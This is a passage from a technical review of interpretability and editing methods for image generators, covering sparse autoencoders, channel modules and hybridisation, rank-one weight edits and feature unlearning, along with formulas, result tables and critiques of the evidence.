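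On 1,000 test edits, a single direction achieved up to 86% of the gain from a reference method that had access to the activations of a suitable target image. This is promising for one direction, but it is the best result among several configurations, and Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and kept the best. They also measured the gain with SigLIP 2, which they had also used to help select the features. As with the segmentation network in *GAN Dissection*, an independent measure would be better.

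Some sparse autoencoders for image generation are trained outside the generator. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) trains one on the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. It compares the autoencoder's codes for two prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keeps the entries that increase most, and adds them to the encoding of "woman" with adjustable strength. In the paper's examples, the laugh grows gradually and other people in the picture stay the same. The edits work in both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 because the two generators use this same text encoder. For the same reason, we learn little from them about how either generator draws a laugh.

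El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, also work on the text side but choose the concepts in advance, which makes the labels clear but rules out discovering new concepts. They reserve ten numbers for each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", and learn their values from about 1,500 prompts. Replacing brown hair with blond worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including images with combinations missing from the training prompts. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes altered other parts of the image.

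### Interpreting and retraining sparse autoencoders

Features from a sparse autoencoder still need interpreting, and the strongest examples can mislead here too. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out that two features may be active on the same parts of the same images and yet represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. They strengthen or weaken one feature, convert the result back into an image and look at the difference. If $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $w_k$ its direction, they replace the activations $h$ with

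$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. The formula changes the original activations rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so errors in the reconstruction don't affect the image.

To test whether this helps, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features and asked which of two new images would activate each feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On bird photographs, for one vision network, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when given only the strongest examples and 68.2% when also given the altered images. Replacing the altered images with examples of low activation raised this to 73.0%, and using all three kinds of evidence gave 74.8%.

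The altered images helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but by at most about three percentage points. Examples with low activation helped more in all eight, and they are easier to collect. These experiments used networks that recognise images, so the benefit could differ for generators.

A more basic problem is that another training run may produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained sparse autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

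Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, a smaller language model. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, an angle of no more than about 46 degrees. By this fairly generous standard, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% isn't surprising, since the models and dictionary sizes differ.

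Removing even four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less harm to the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. The unstable features also more often represented superficial patterns, such as punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. This is probably because two runs can learn the same plane but describe it with different axes, much like the rotation problem with latent variables.

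Both studies used language models, so they don't establish how often features change between training runs in sparse autoencoders trained on image generators. A second run might add some entries to a list of a generator's concepts and lose others. Training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur is a practical precaution. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

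## Finding groups of channels that can be changed independently

Unlike *GAN Dissection*, the method of Besserve and colleagues doesn't need a list of objects. They look for groups of channels within a layer that they can change without making the rest inconsistent. A person then identifies what each group controls.

### Which combinations a layer can produce

Suppose one group of channels in a face generator draws the left half of a pair of glasses and another draws the right half. In every face the generator produces, either both groups are on or both are off. Combining the first group's activations from a face with glasses and the second group's from a face without them produces half a pair, which the generator never draws without this intervention.

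Now suppose the first group draws the whole pair of spectacles, the second draws a hat, and the generator produces faces with both, either one, or neither. Each group is a module, because exchanging it between two faces gives a face that the generator could have produced anyway.

Besserve and colleagues treat the generator as a causal graph. Each internal variable is a node, with arrows from the variables used to compute it. In most sciences, researchers have to infer such a graph from data, but here the programmer wrote it, so counterfactual questions have exact answers. To see how an image would have looked if a channel had taken a different value, one keeps the latent variables fixed, overwrites the channel and recomputes everything that depends on it.

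Let $v$ be the activations of a chosen group of channels and $\tilde v$ those of the rest of the layer. As the latent variables run through all their values, the group takes values in a set $\mathcal V$ and the rest takes values in a set $\tilde{\mathcal V}$. The group is a module if the values that the whole layer can take are

$$\mathcal V_{\text{layer}}=\tilde{\mathcal V}\times\mathcal V$$

so that every value of the group occurs with every value of the rest. In the half-spectacles example, each set has two values, but the layer produces only two of the four pairs.

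An intervention is faithful if the unmodified generator could also have produced the resulting output. Exchanging a module between two samples is always faithful, but setting a channel to a very large value usually isn't, because it can push many later activations to their limits and leave an artefact.

Besserve and colleagues call a change to an image intrinsically disentangled if it can be made by altering a single group of internal variables and the result is always another image within the generator's range. Ordinary disentanglement, which they call extrinsic, concerns changes to the latent variables. They prove that an intervention on a group is faithful exactly when its effect is intrinsically disentangled with respect to that group. The proof assumes that different latent values always give different images, which is hard to check in a real network.

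This definition depends on which combinations are possible, whereas statistical disentanglement also depends on how common they are. Hats could occur with spectacles in 90% of the generated faces and still have their own module. This helps with attributes that are correlated in the data, as long as the generator can still produce the rarer combinations. If it can't produce a bearded woman, for example, any exchange of channels that gives a woman a beard is unfaithful.

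A group of channels is certain to be a module if it shares no latent variables with the rest of the layer, because one can then choose the two sets of variables separately. Few generators meet this condition. DCGAN's first layer multiplies all 100 latent variables by a matrix, so every channel generally depends on all of them. One therefore has to test whether such a network has modules, and the answer will probably be approximate.

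The definition also admits useless modules. A channel that never changes meets it, because exchanging that channel has no effect. One therefore has to measure how much a group affects the image as well as whether the result looks right.

### From pairs of samples to clusters of channels

Besserve and colleagues intervene by hybridisation. They draw two sets of latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and generate an image from each. Then they recompute the first image with the chosen group's activations taken from the second:

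$$y_{\text{hybrid}}=f\big(\tilde v(z_1),\,v(z_2)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the generator after the layer. Unlike setting channels to zero, this gives the group values that the network really computes, although the network may never compute them together with $\tilde v(z_1)$.

The influence map of a group is the average size of the change at each pixel over many pairs:

$$\mathrm{IM}=\mathbb E_{z_1,z_2}\Big[\big|f(\tilde v(z_1),v(z_2))-f(\tilde v(z_1),v(z_1))\big|\Big]$$

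Without the absolute value, the changes would average to zero if an exchange brightened the hair in half the pairs and darkened it equally in the other half. Besserve and colleagues average the map over the three colours, and also over all pixels when they want a single number for the group's influence.

A layer of 64 channels has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible groups, so nobody can try them all. Besserve and colleagues compute a map for every single channel and then group channels with similar maps. They smooth each map with a small sliding window, set the quarter of the pixels with the highest values to 1 and set the others to 0. Each flattened map becomes a row of a matrix $S$, which they approximate by non-negative matrix factorisation:

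$$S\approx WH,\qquad W\ge0,\quad H\ge0$$

The $K$ rows of $H$ are template regions, and $W$ gives the weight of each template in each channel's map. Since no entry is negative, templates cannot cancel each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts of the image. Each channel joins the cluster whose template has the largest weight in its map. A person chooses $K$. The last step is to hybridise whole clusters.

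The threshold makes the maps easy to compare but discards information. In a 64 × 64 image, it marks about 1,024 pixels, a quarter of the image, for every channel. If a channel affects only the mouth, the marked area also includes a good deal of the surrounding face. If a channel affects the whole image evenly, the choice of which quarter to mark is more or less arbitrary. The threshold also gives weak and strong channels equal weight.

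The 2020 version includes a proof that the procedure finds the correct groups in a simplified generator. Its latent variables are independent and identically distributed, each one feeds its own group of hidden variables, and each group affects its own region of the image. The number of dimensions grows from step to step, and the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, which ensures that different latent values give different images. Each group is then a module, and the influence map of any variable in it covers exactly that group's region. Further conditions on the regions make the factorisation unique. Some such condition is necessary because clustering can't separate two groups that affect the same pixels, since their thresholded maps are the same.

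This result supports using the procedure on networks made of modules that each affect their own part of the image. It doesn't show whether a trained face generator is such a network.

### Background, face and hair

Besserve and colleagues applied the procedure to a β-VAE and a DCGAN trained on CelebA, mostly using a layer with 64 channels. In the VAE, three clusters gave templates that were easy to label as background, face and hair. Exchanging the face cluster put one person's facial features under another person's hair without a visible seam. The two faces in each pair were reconstructions of real photographs, so these examples are weaker evidence about faces generated from random latent variables.

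To check that three clusters was a reasonable number, they split the channels' maps at random into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that the runs shared one part. After matching up the clusters, they counted how often a channel in the shared part got the same label in both runs. With three clusters, the labels agreed more than 90% of the time. With four, agreement dropped considerably. K-means, a more standard clustering method, was less consistent.

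This shows that the clusters hardly depend on which of the network's channels one includes, but a VAE trained from a different random seed might still have different clusters.

Some channels had maps that spread over several regions. Leaving them out gave purer clusters, but exchanging those clusters then had less effect on the image.

When Besserve and colleagues trained the VAE with one-tenth the weight on the KL penalty, its images improved, but some hybrids showed faint traces of both people's hair. Better images came with channels that were slightly harder to separate, at least in these two models.

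The DCGAN's clusters were also most stable when there were three, but they were harder to interpret. One combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the image, including hair and background. The hybrids still looked good. So neither stable clusters nor good-looking hybrids show that the clusters correspond to parts a person would name.

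The method also benefits from the alignment of CelebA's faces. Hair is nearly always at the top and sides of the image, so an average over many faces still shows where a hair channel acts. If faces could appear anywhere in the frame, the average maps of a hair channel and an eye channel would both spread over the whole image. Even with aligned faces, channels for hair colour and hair shape affect the same pixels and would probably end up in one cluster.

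Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that data without a fixed layout may need a different approach, such as principal component analysis of the changes caused by hybridisation. Their preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, where the positions of animals and vehicles vary, were harder to adjust. Several influence maps clearly matched foreground objects, and others matched the background.

### Koalas and teddy bears

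The 2020 version adds two larger pretrained models, BigGAN and a face generator called BEGAN. In both, Besserve and colleagues intervened on two successive layers, probably because these networks have skip connections, which carry information past a layer. Exchanging channels in only one layer can still let the original information reach later layers through those connections.

For BEGAN, they used FID to check whether the hybrids were plausible. They compared sets of 10,000 images and divided every score by the FID between real images and ordinary generated images. On this scale, the three kinds of hybrid were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.10 from the ordinary generated images. They were 1.02 to 1.16 from the real images, compared with 1 for ordinary generated images.

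These figures make it unlikely that the exchange ruined most of the faces. They don't establish that the hybrids are faithful, because FID compares only means and covariances, which a few impossible faces would barely change. FID could also be low because the exchange changed very little. Comparing each cluster with random groups of channels that have the same total influence would be more informative.

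BigGAN generates images of a requested ImageNet class. Besserve and colleagues mixed koalas with teddy bears and, in a second experiment, cocks with ostriches. Some of the results looked roughly like a teddy bear in the surroundings where ImageNet usually shows koalas. They gave three randomly chosen hybrids to four image classifiers:

| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
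| ResNet-V2-50 | koala | koala | koala |
| Inception-v3 | koala | koala | teddy |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | koala | teddy | koala |
| NASNet-Large | koala | teddy | teddy |

They argue that a good classifier should recognise a teddy bear even in a tree, and conclude that NASNet-Large is more robust to a change of context than the other classifiers. Three images are far too few for such a ranking, since one different answer could produce a tie. The label "koala" may also be partly right, if the exchange gave the toy a koala's fur as well as a koala's surroundings. People would have to label a large set of hybrids before anyone could score classifiers this way.

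Besserve and colleagues also measured the entropy of ResNet's predictions, which is high when a classifier divides its probability among many classes. Entropy was much lower for exchanges in an earlier block of BigGAN, where the hybrids had well-rendered textures, than in later blocks. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on an object's texture. In the other experiment, one module produced a bird with a mixture of cock and ostrich shapes, and the classifier was correspondingly uncertain.

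### When mixing leaves the normal range

Later research on other kinds of network shows how hard it is to meet the definition of a module. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider a layer with two activations that, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

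They prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the normal range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. This requirement is the module condition applied to each activation separately. The condition is weaker when a layer is divided into a few large groups, because the activations within a group may depend on each other in any way.

Moving activations outside their normal range does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that distinguishes class A from class B, and add the average difference between the classes to the activations for an example of B. The network's answer changes to A, but in one case this happens only because a unit becomes active that is inactive for every ordinary example of either class. The experiment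 then gives no information about how the network normally recognises A.

The same could happen in a hybrid face. Even if the join is seamless, the later layers may have processed the new combination through a computation they never use for ordinary faces. Comparing the activations in the layers after the exchange with those of normal samples would help detect this.

Grant and colleagues also tried to remedy this by choosing the directions to exchange so that the altered activations stay close to natural ones. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Their experiments used language models and small classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to image generators.

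Interpretability researchers now use the same kind of activation patching, which they call an "interchange intervention", to test how accurately a proposed explanation predicts the network's output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, but uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how well an explanation matches the network. An explanation can pass this test even if exchanging activations takes the network outside its normal range.

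*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) applies a related check to latent variables, resampling one at a time and measuring how strongly the variables affect one another in the learned generative process.

### Faithful hybrids and new combinations

Besserve and colleagues want hybrids to be faithful and also to show objects in surroundings where they never appeared in the training data. These aims conflict because a faithful hybrid is by definition an image that the generator could have produced without intervention. If the generator has learned exactly the range of its training data, a faithful hybrid can't contain a combination that the data lacked.

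Part of the conflict disappears if the generator can produce more kinds of images than its training data contains. It may be able to put a teddy bear in a tree, but only from latent values that random sampling almost never draws. Hybridisation is then a convenient way to produce such images.

Otherwise, the new combination has to come from an unfaithful intervention that happens to work. Whether it works depends on how the later layers respond to a pair of activations they never received together in training. For example, in *GAN Dissection*, the later layers of a church generator didn't draw a door in the sky.

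One can guarantee good behaviour on new combinations by restricting the generator. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that compute a separate image from each block of latent variables and add the images up:

$$f(z)=\sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

In one experiment, each picture contained two balls at different heights, and the training set never had both balls in the upper half. For an additive decoder, the three combinations in the training set determine the missing one:

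$$f(\text{high},\text{high})=f(\text{high},\text{low})+f(\text{low},\text{high})-f(\text{low},\text{low})$$

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if a decoder of this kind reconstructs the training data perfectly, it also gives the correct image for every combination of block values that each occurred in training, even if the values never occurred together. They assume that the true process behind the images is also additive and is sufficiently non-linear, and that the training combinations form a connected region.

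In the experiment, a score from 0 to 100 measured how well the learned latent variables matched the balls' true heights. On pictures with both balls high, the additive decoder averaged 89.5 over ten runs and an unrestricted decoder averaged 73.7. Both had reconstructed the training pictures well, but only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half.

Disentanglement on the training data isn't enough by itself, because two decoders can agree on all the familiar combinations and differ on new ones. This also applies to hybrids. The guarantee for additive decoders doesn't cover hybrids from a convolutional generator, because the layers after the exchange are non-linear and don't simply add up the contributions of the groups. The additivity that the guarantee requires also prevents a decoder from showing one ball partly hidden behind another. Even a correctly computed new combination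 may be nonsense if its parts can't occur together in the world.

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a more general condition for generating new combinations. A model can generate a peacock eating rice only if it has already learned the relevant interaction from another example, such as a chicken eating rice. According to the theory, parts transfer to new settings more easily when the causal graph is sparse, meaning that each part depends on few others.

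Built-in restrictions may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025), a model with a constrained decoder was 83.4% accurate on unseen combinations, and one with a flexible Transformer decoder was 78.5% accurate. Both were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. The flexible decoder had no rule that kept its parts separate, so something about the training probably encouraged it to recombine them. The comparison used one dataset and measured recognition accuracy, which is a different test from inspecting hybrid images.

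### Independent mechanisms

In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (2021), Besserve, Sun and colleagues made going beyond the training data their explicit goal. They split the generator by depth into an earlier function $f_1$ and a later function $f_2$. If the two correspond to separate mechanisms in the world, changing $f_1$ alone should produce the images that a similar change in the world would produce.

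The main example uses two convolutions to generate pairs of eyes. The first places two dots on an empty grid, and the second draws an eye at each dot. Stretching the first convolution's weights sideways moves the eyes apart without making them wider, as one would expect for a face with wider-set eyes.

But many other pairs of convolutions produce the same images. Training may put part of the eye's shape into the first convolution and compensate in the second. The unmodified samples are still perfect, but stretching the first convolution distorts the eyes. This resembles the rotation problem with latent variables, except that the ambiguity is between two layers.

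To detect it, Besserve and colleagues compare the strengths of the two convolutions at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the strengths at frequency $i$, and angle brackets denote the average over frequencies, the test is whether

$$\rho=\frac{\langle a^2b^2\rangle}{\langle a^2\rangle\langle b^2\rangle}$$

is close to 1. It equals 1 when $a^2$ and $b^2$ are uncorrelated, which is what one would expect if the two mechanisms have nothing to do with each other.

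Ordinary training can spoil this property. The output depends only on the product $ab$, so at one frequency the training problem amounts to minimising $(C-ab)^2$ for noisy observations $C$. With step size $\eta$ and error $r=C-ab$, a training step adds $2\eta rb$ to $a$ and $2\eta ra$ to $b$. Working out the squares gives

$$a^2-b^2\ \longrightarrow\ (1-4\eta^2r^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

The noise keeps $r$ from settling at zero, so for small steps the difference keeps shrinking until $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal. This shrinking can't be detected from the loss, because their product still fits the data.

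Suppose the true strengths of the two convolutions at four frequencies are $a=(1,1,2,2)$ and $b=(1,2,1,2)$. Then $\rho$ is 1. After a long drift, both convolutions have the strengths $(1,\sqrt2,\sqrt2,2)$. The products are unchanged, but $\rho$ has risen to about 1.23.

To see whether this happens in a real generator, Besserve and colleagues stretched all the activation grids in one layer of a face VAE by a factor of 1.5. In the intermediate layer, the eyes moved apart and mostly kept their size. In the next layer, the same stretch caused slight vertical artefacts after 10,000 training iterations and worse ones after another 40,000. Alternating the usual training steps with steps that push $\rho$ towards 1 limited these artefacts.

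The measured error is harder to interpret than the pictures. It is the pixel difference from a stretched finished image. Stretching widens the eyes as well as moving them apart, so a generator that correctly moved them apart without widening them would still show an error. The growing artefacts are consistent with drift but don't prove that it caused them, because longer training also changes a network in other ways. The effect of the extra training steps is better evidence, because those steps target the suspected cause.

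The theory assumes that the data come from a process with the same two-part form as the generator and that training fits the data perfectly. It also covers only reversible changes, such as stretching or shifting. Hybridisation irreversibly overwrites activations with fixed values, so the theory doesn't justify the koala and teddy-bear experiments.

The clusters might also be used to deliberately produce images outside the model's range. Besserve and colleagues found the hair channels in the last hidden layer of a face VAE and changed how the final convolution turns them into colours. The VAE then produced fluorescent hair, which is very rare in CelebA, and kept each person's haircut. This works partly because the last layer converts channels directly into colours, so no later layer can alter the result.

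### Building the modules in

Instead of searching a finished network for modules, one can train a network that has them. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021), Sauer and Geiger divide image generation into separate mechanisms for an object's shape, its texture and the background, so a user can request the shape of one class with the texture of another. They report that training classifiers on such images can make the classifiers more robust to unfamiliar data, with a marginal drop in accuracy on the original task. Unlike with hybridisation, the user knows in advance what each part controls, but can exchange only the parts that the designers chose.

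Experiments on much smaller networks support the idea that a modular design helps with new combinations. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trains networks to compute functions of the form

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\chi\big[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)\big]$$

A network with a separate path for each input generalised far outside its training data. A fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer generalised much worse, although networks of a reasonable size can represent the function without separate paths. The test's designers knew that the function had two parts and which input belonged to each. Someone training a generator on photographs usually has to guess how many parts there are and which inputs belong to each.

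## Changing the weights and checking for side effects

Ablation and hybridisation leave the weights unchanged. A lasting change to the model requires altering them by retraining on altered data, fine-tuning or editing a single layer.

Retraining is the obvious choice for someone who still has the data. To stop a face generator from drawing glasses, the owner could delete every photograph with glasses and retrain. But people who wear glasses are older on average, so the new model would also generate younger faces. Retraining is also slow, taking about three days with eight GPUs for a Progressive GAN on celebrity faces, according to *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (Moon, Cho and Kim, 2023).

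Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, usually briefly and with a new objective. Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on four GPUs to remove a feature from the same kind of generator. However, fine-tuning may change every weight, and the new objective often depends on only a few examples.

Editing one layer restricts the change further. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes such edits in language models as a special kind of fine-tuning, which also fits image generators. The simplest edit makes an ablation permanent by setting to zero all the weights that connect a channel to later layers. This removes everything the channel contributes, including anything useful. A more selective edit changes how the layer responds to one pattern of activations across many channels.

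### A layer as a memory

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to let users change a rule in a generator, such as which churches get a dome, by giving one or a few examples. They first considered fine-tuning all the weights so that the example images match the user's versions and all other images stay the same. This tends to overfit, because with so many weights the generator can learn to reproduce the examples without applying the change anywhere else. They therefore changed the weights of only one layer and compared that layer's outputs instead of finished images.

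In a convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3 × 3 patch, the 512 input activations at one position form a vector $k$, called the key. The layer turns the key into a value $v$, the 2,304 numbers that this position contributes to a 3 × 3 patch across all 256 output channels. If we ignore the non-linear steps for now, $v=Wk$, where $W$ holds the layer's weights as a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

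We can thus view the layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. In the generators that Bau and colleagues studied, similar places in different images have similar keys, and each value produces a small piece of the scene. To replace domes with trees, one changes the value for the dome key.

Changing the value for one key without affecting the others would be easy if all the keys were perpendicular. But a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular keys, and a generator needs to handle many more situations than that. The keys therefore overlap, and changing the value for one also changes the values for others.

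### The rank-one update

Let the columns of $K$ be keys from many generated images, and let $V$ hold the values that the layer currently returns for them. We want new weights that return the value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise change as little as possible:

$$W_1=\arg\min_W\|V-WK\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Wk_*=v_*$$

This is a constrained least-squares problem. Its solution is

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,d^\top,\qquad d=C^{-1}k_*,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{d^\top k_*}$$

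where $W_0$ is the old matrix and $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over all the keys. If the keys average to zero, $C$ is their covariance matrix. The change $\Lambda d^\top$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same vector, $d$. This vector depends on the key but not on the new value. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $d^\top k$, so the update has no effect on keys perpendicular to $d$.

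Researchers have since applied the method to language models. According to *EngramEdit* (2026), ROME, which edits single facts, also matches the new target exactly while minimising the error on everything it should preserve.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how side effects arise. Let the old weights be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns each key unchanged. We want the key $(1,0)$ to give $(1,1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Suppose $C$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then $d=(\tfrac43,-\tfrac23)$, $\Lambda=(0,\tfrac34)$ and

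$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix meets the target exactly. But the output for the key $(0,1)$, which nobody asked to change, goes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.5)$.

An update that ignores the covariance would use $k_*$ itself as the direction and give a matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. This doesn't change the output for $(0,1)$, but it does more harm on average. For example, suppose three quarters of the keys are $(1,1)$ and one quarter are $(1,-1)$, which gives this $C$. The table shows how far each output moves.

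| Update | Change for $(0,1)$ | Change for the common key $(1,1)$ | Change for the rare key $(1,-1)$ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the covariance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the covariance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

No linear update that meets the target can get below 0.75. The two keys in use add up to twice $(1,0)$, so the changes in their outputs must add up to twice the requested change, and at least one output must change. Side effects are therefore unavoidable whenever other keys have a component in the target key's direction.

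The covariance-based update lowers the average change in output by changing the common key's output less, and the rare key's output more, than the cruder update would. An edit can therefore look good on average and still damage unusual images.

Correcting a side effect afterwards may partly undo the edit. If we apply the same method again to restore the output for $(0,1)$, the output for $(1,0)$ changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0.75)$. Requiring both outputs from the start avoids this, but gives the cruder update again, with its average of 1.

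### Non-linear layers

Real layers also add constants, cut off negative values and often normalise or rescale their channels, so the formula for $\Lambda$ no longer gives the right output. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1=\arg\min_\Lambda\|v_*-f(k_*;\,W_0+\Lambda d^\top)\|$$

Here $f$ is the whole layer, including its non-linear steps. In the example above, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers instead of the layer's roughly 1.2 million weights. In practice, the most precise results came from letting all the layer's weights change freely for ten steps, then projecting the result back onto the permitted direction, and repeating this about 200 times.

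In the editing interface, the user copies an object from one generated image and pastes it into another. The pasted object provides the new value. The user then marks a few other places where the change should apply, and the program computes the direction $d$ from the keys at those places. If the object covers several positions, the update may use several directions, which raises its rank. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single GPU.

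In one example, a user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse and marked the heads of four horses. The edited generator then put hats on horses in many poses, which it hadn't done before the edit. The training photographs showed no horses with hats.

### Domes, spires and trees

Bau and colleagues ran their main tests on StyleGAN2. In a model that generates images of churches, they replaced domes with pointed spires in one edit and with trees in another. They produced 10,000 images per method and used a segmentation network to measure how much of the former dome area it now labelled as building (for the spires) or tree. To measure side effects, they compared the rest of each image before and after the edit using LPIPS, a distance between network features that is zero for identical images. People also compared the realism of the spire images, making 1,000 judgements for each alternative method.

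| Method | Spires: dome area changed | Spires: LPIPS elsewhere | Spires: preferred to the main method | Trees: dome area changed | Trees: LPIPS elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method (with projection) | 92.0% | 0.02 | – | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Direct search for $\Lambda$ | 80.0% | 0.10 | 53.7% | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 38.1% | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 10.2% | 0.31 |
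| Copying pixels between matched images | 70.0% | 0.08 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 0.09 |
| No edit | – | – | 63.8% | – | – |

Fine-tuning did badly, changing less than half of the dome area and a lot outside it. Restricting the change to one layer did not prevent side effects. They became small only when the method also restricted the direction of the change, which is good evidence for the covariance argument.

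People still preferred the original churches to the ones with new spires 63.8% of the time. The 92% is also based on a loose criterion. The segmentation network only has to label the area as building, so a blank wall in place of the dome would count as a success.

The evidence for the tree edit is weaker. The main method changed less than half of the dome area, hardly more than copying pixels did, and there are no realism ratings because the result was meant to be fantastical. Replacing one kind of roof with another seems easier than creating a combination that the training data lacked.

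A third edit, which gave faces an open-mouthed smile, raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4% to 84.4%. People liked the edited faces about as much as the original ones, so the edit was fairly safe. Copying pixels raised the share to 94.8%, but people preferred those images only 9.8% of the time.

All the StyleGAN2 images came from truncated sampling, which produces fewer unusual images than ordinary sampling, so the tests may understate the damage to rare content.

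### Removing watermarks and glasses

Some generated images of churches had text across them that looked like a stock-photo watermark. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten images and used these to compare a rank-one edit with ablation. In 1,000 images from the original model, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Ablating the 30 channels most closely related to the text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Ablating 60 channels left four and began to distort the buildings. The rank-one edit removed all the watermarks and changed the buildings little.

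The comparison favours editing a pattern across channels over switching whole channels off. But the two methods weren't independent, because the target value for the edit came from an image in which ablation had worked. Finding no watermarks in 1,000 images is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

An edit can remove most of an object but leave traces. A rank-three edit removed the glasses from generated faces, but some faces kept the arms of the glasses or the distortion that lenses cause around the eyes. A program that only checks for glasses might miss these traces.

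Moon and colleagues removed features from GANs and VAEs by fine-tuning. They sorted generated images by whether they had the feature, then subtracted one group's average latent variables from the other's to get a direction. They trained a copy of the generator to reproduce the original image when the latent variables don't contain the feature, and otherwise to output the image the original generator would produce if the latent variables were shifted along that direction to remove the feature.

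They compared the result with models that had gone through much longer training on data without the feature. These are some of their results, with the original value first in each cell:

| Generator and feature | Images with the feature, before → after | With long training | FID, before → after | With long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, fringes | 6.74% → 0.42% | 0.49% | 48.05 → 49.82 | 51.37 |
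| Very Deep VAE, beards | 7.22% → 2.41% | 1.09% | 82.92 → 86.15 | 84.49 |
| StyleGAN, glasses | 6.16% → 0.19% | – | 20.86 → 23.86 | – |
| StyleGAN, hats | 2.10% → 0.12% | – | 21.00 → 24.75 | – |

A few minutes of fine-tuning worked about as well as the long training for the Progressive GAN, but in the VAE it left more than twice as many beards as the long training did. The same classifier sorted the images at the start and counted the features afterward, so it could have missed the same cases both times.

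Some increase in FID is expected because the training data still contain the removed feature. But removing hats from 2% of StyleGAN's images raised FID more than removing glasses from 6% did, which suggests that the fine-tuning also altered images without hats.

A small user study gives clearer evidence of side effects. Moon and colleagues showed 13 people pairs of faces that StyleGAN had generated from the same latent variables before and after it was modified to remove glasses. In 45% of cases, people thought that only the glasses had changed. They saw one or two other changes in 43% of cases and more than two in 12%. Most participants still rated the image quality as similar, so checking only image quality would have missed these side effects.

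Glasses and age are correlated in the photographs, so the direction in latent space that removes glasses also makes a person look younger. Fine-tuning builds this side effect into the weights. A better direction would help more than longer fine-tuning, which would only make the model reproduce the same error more accurately.

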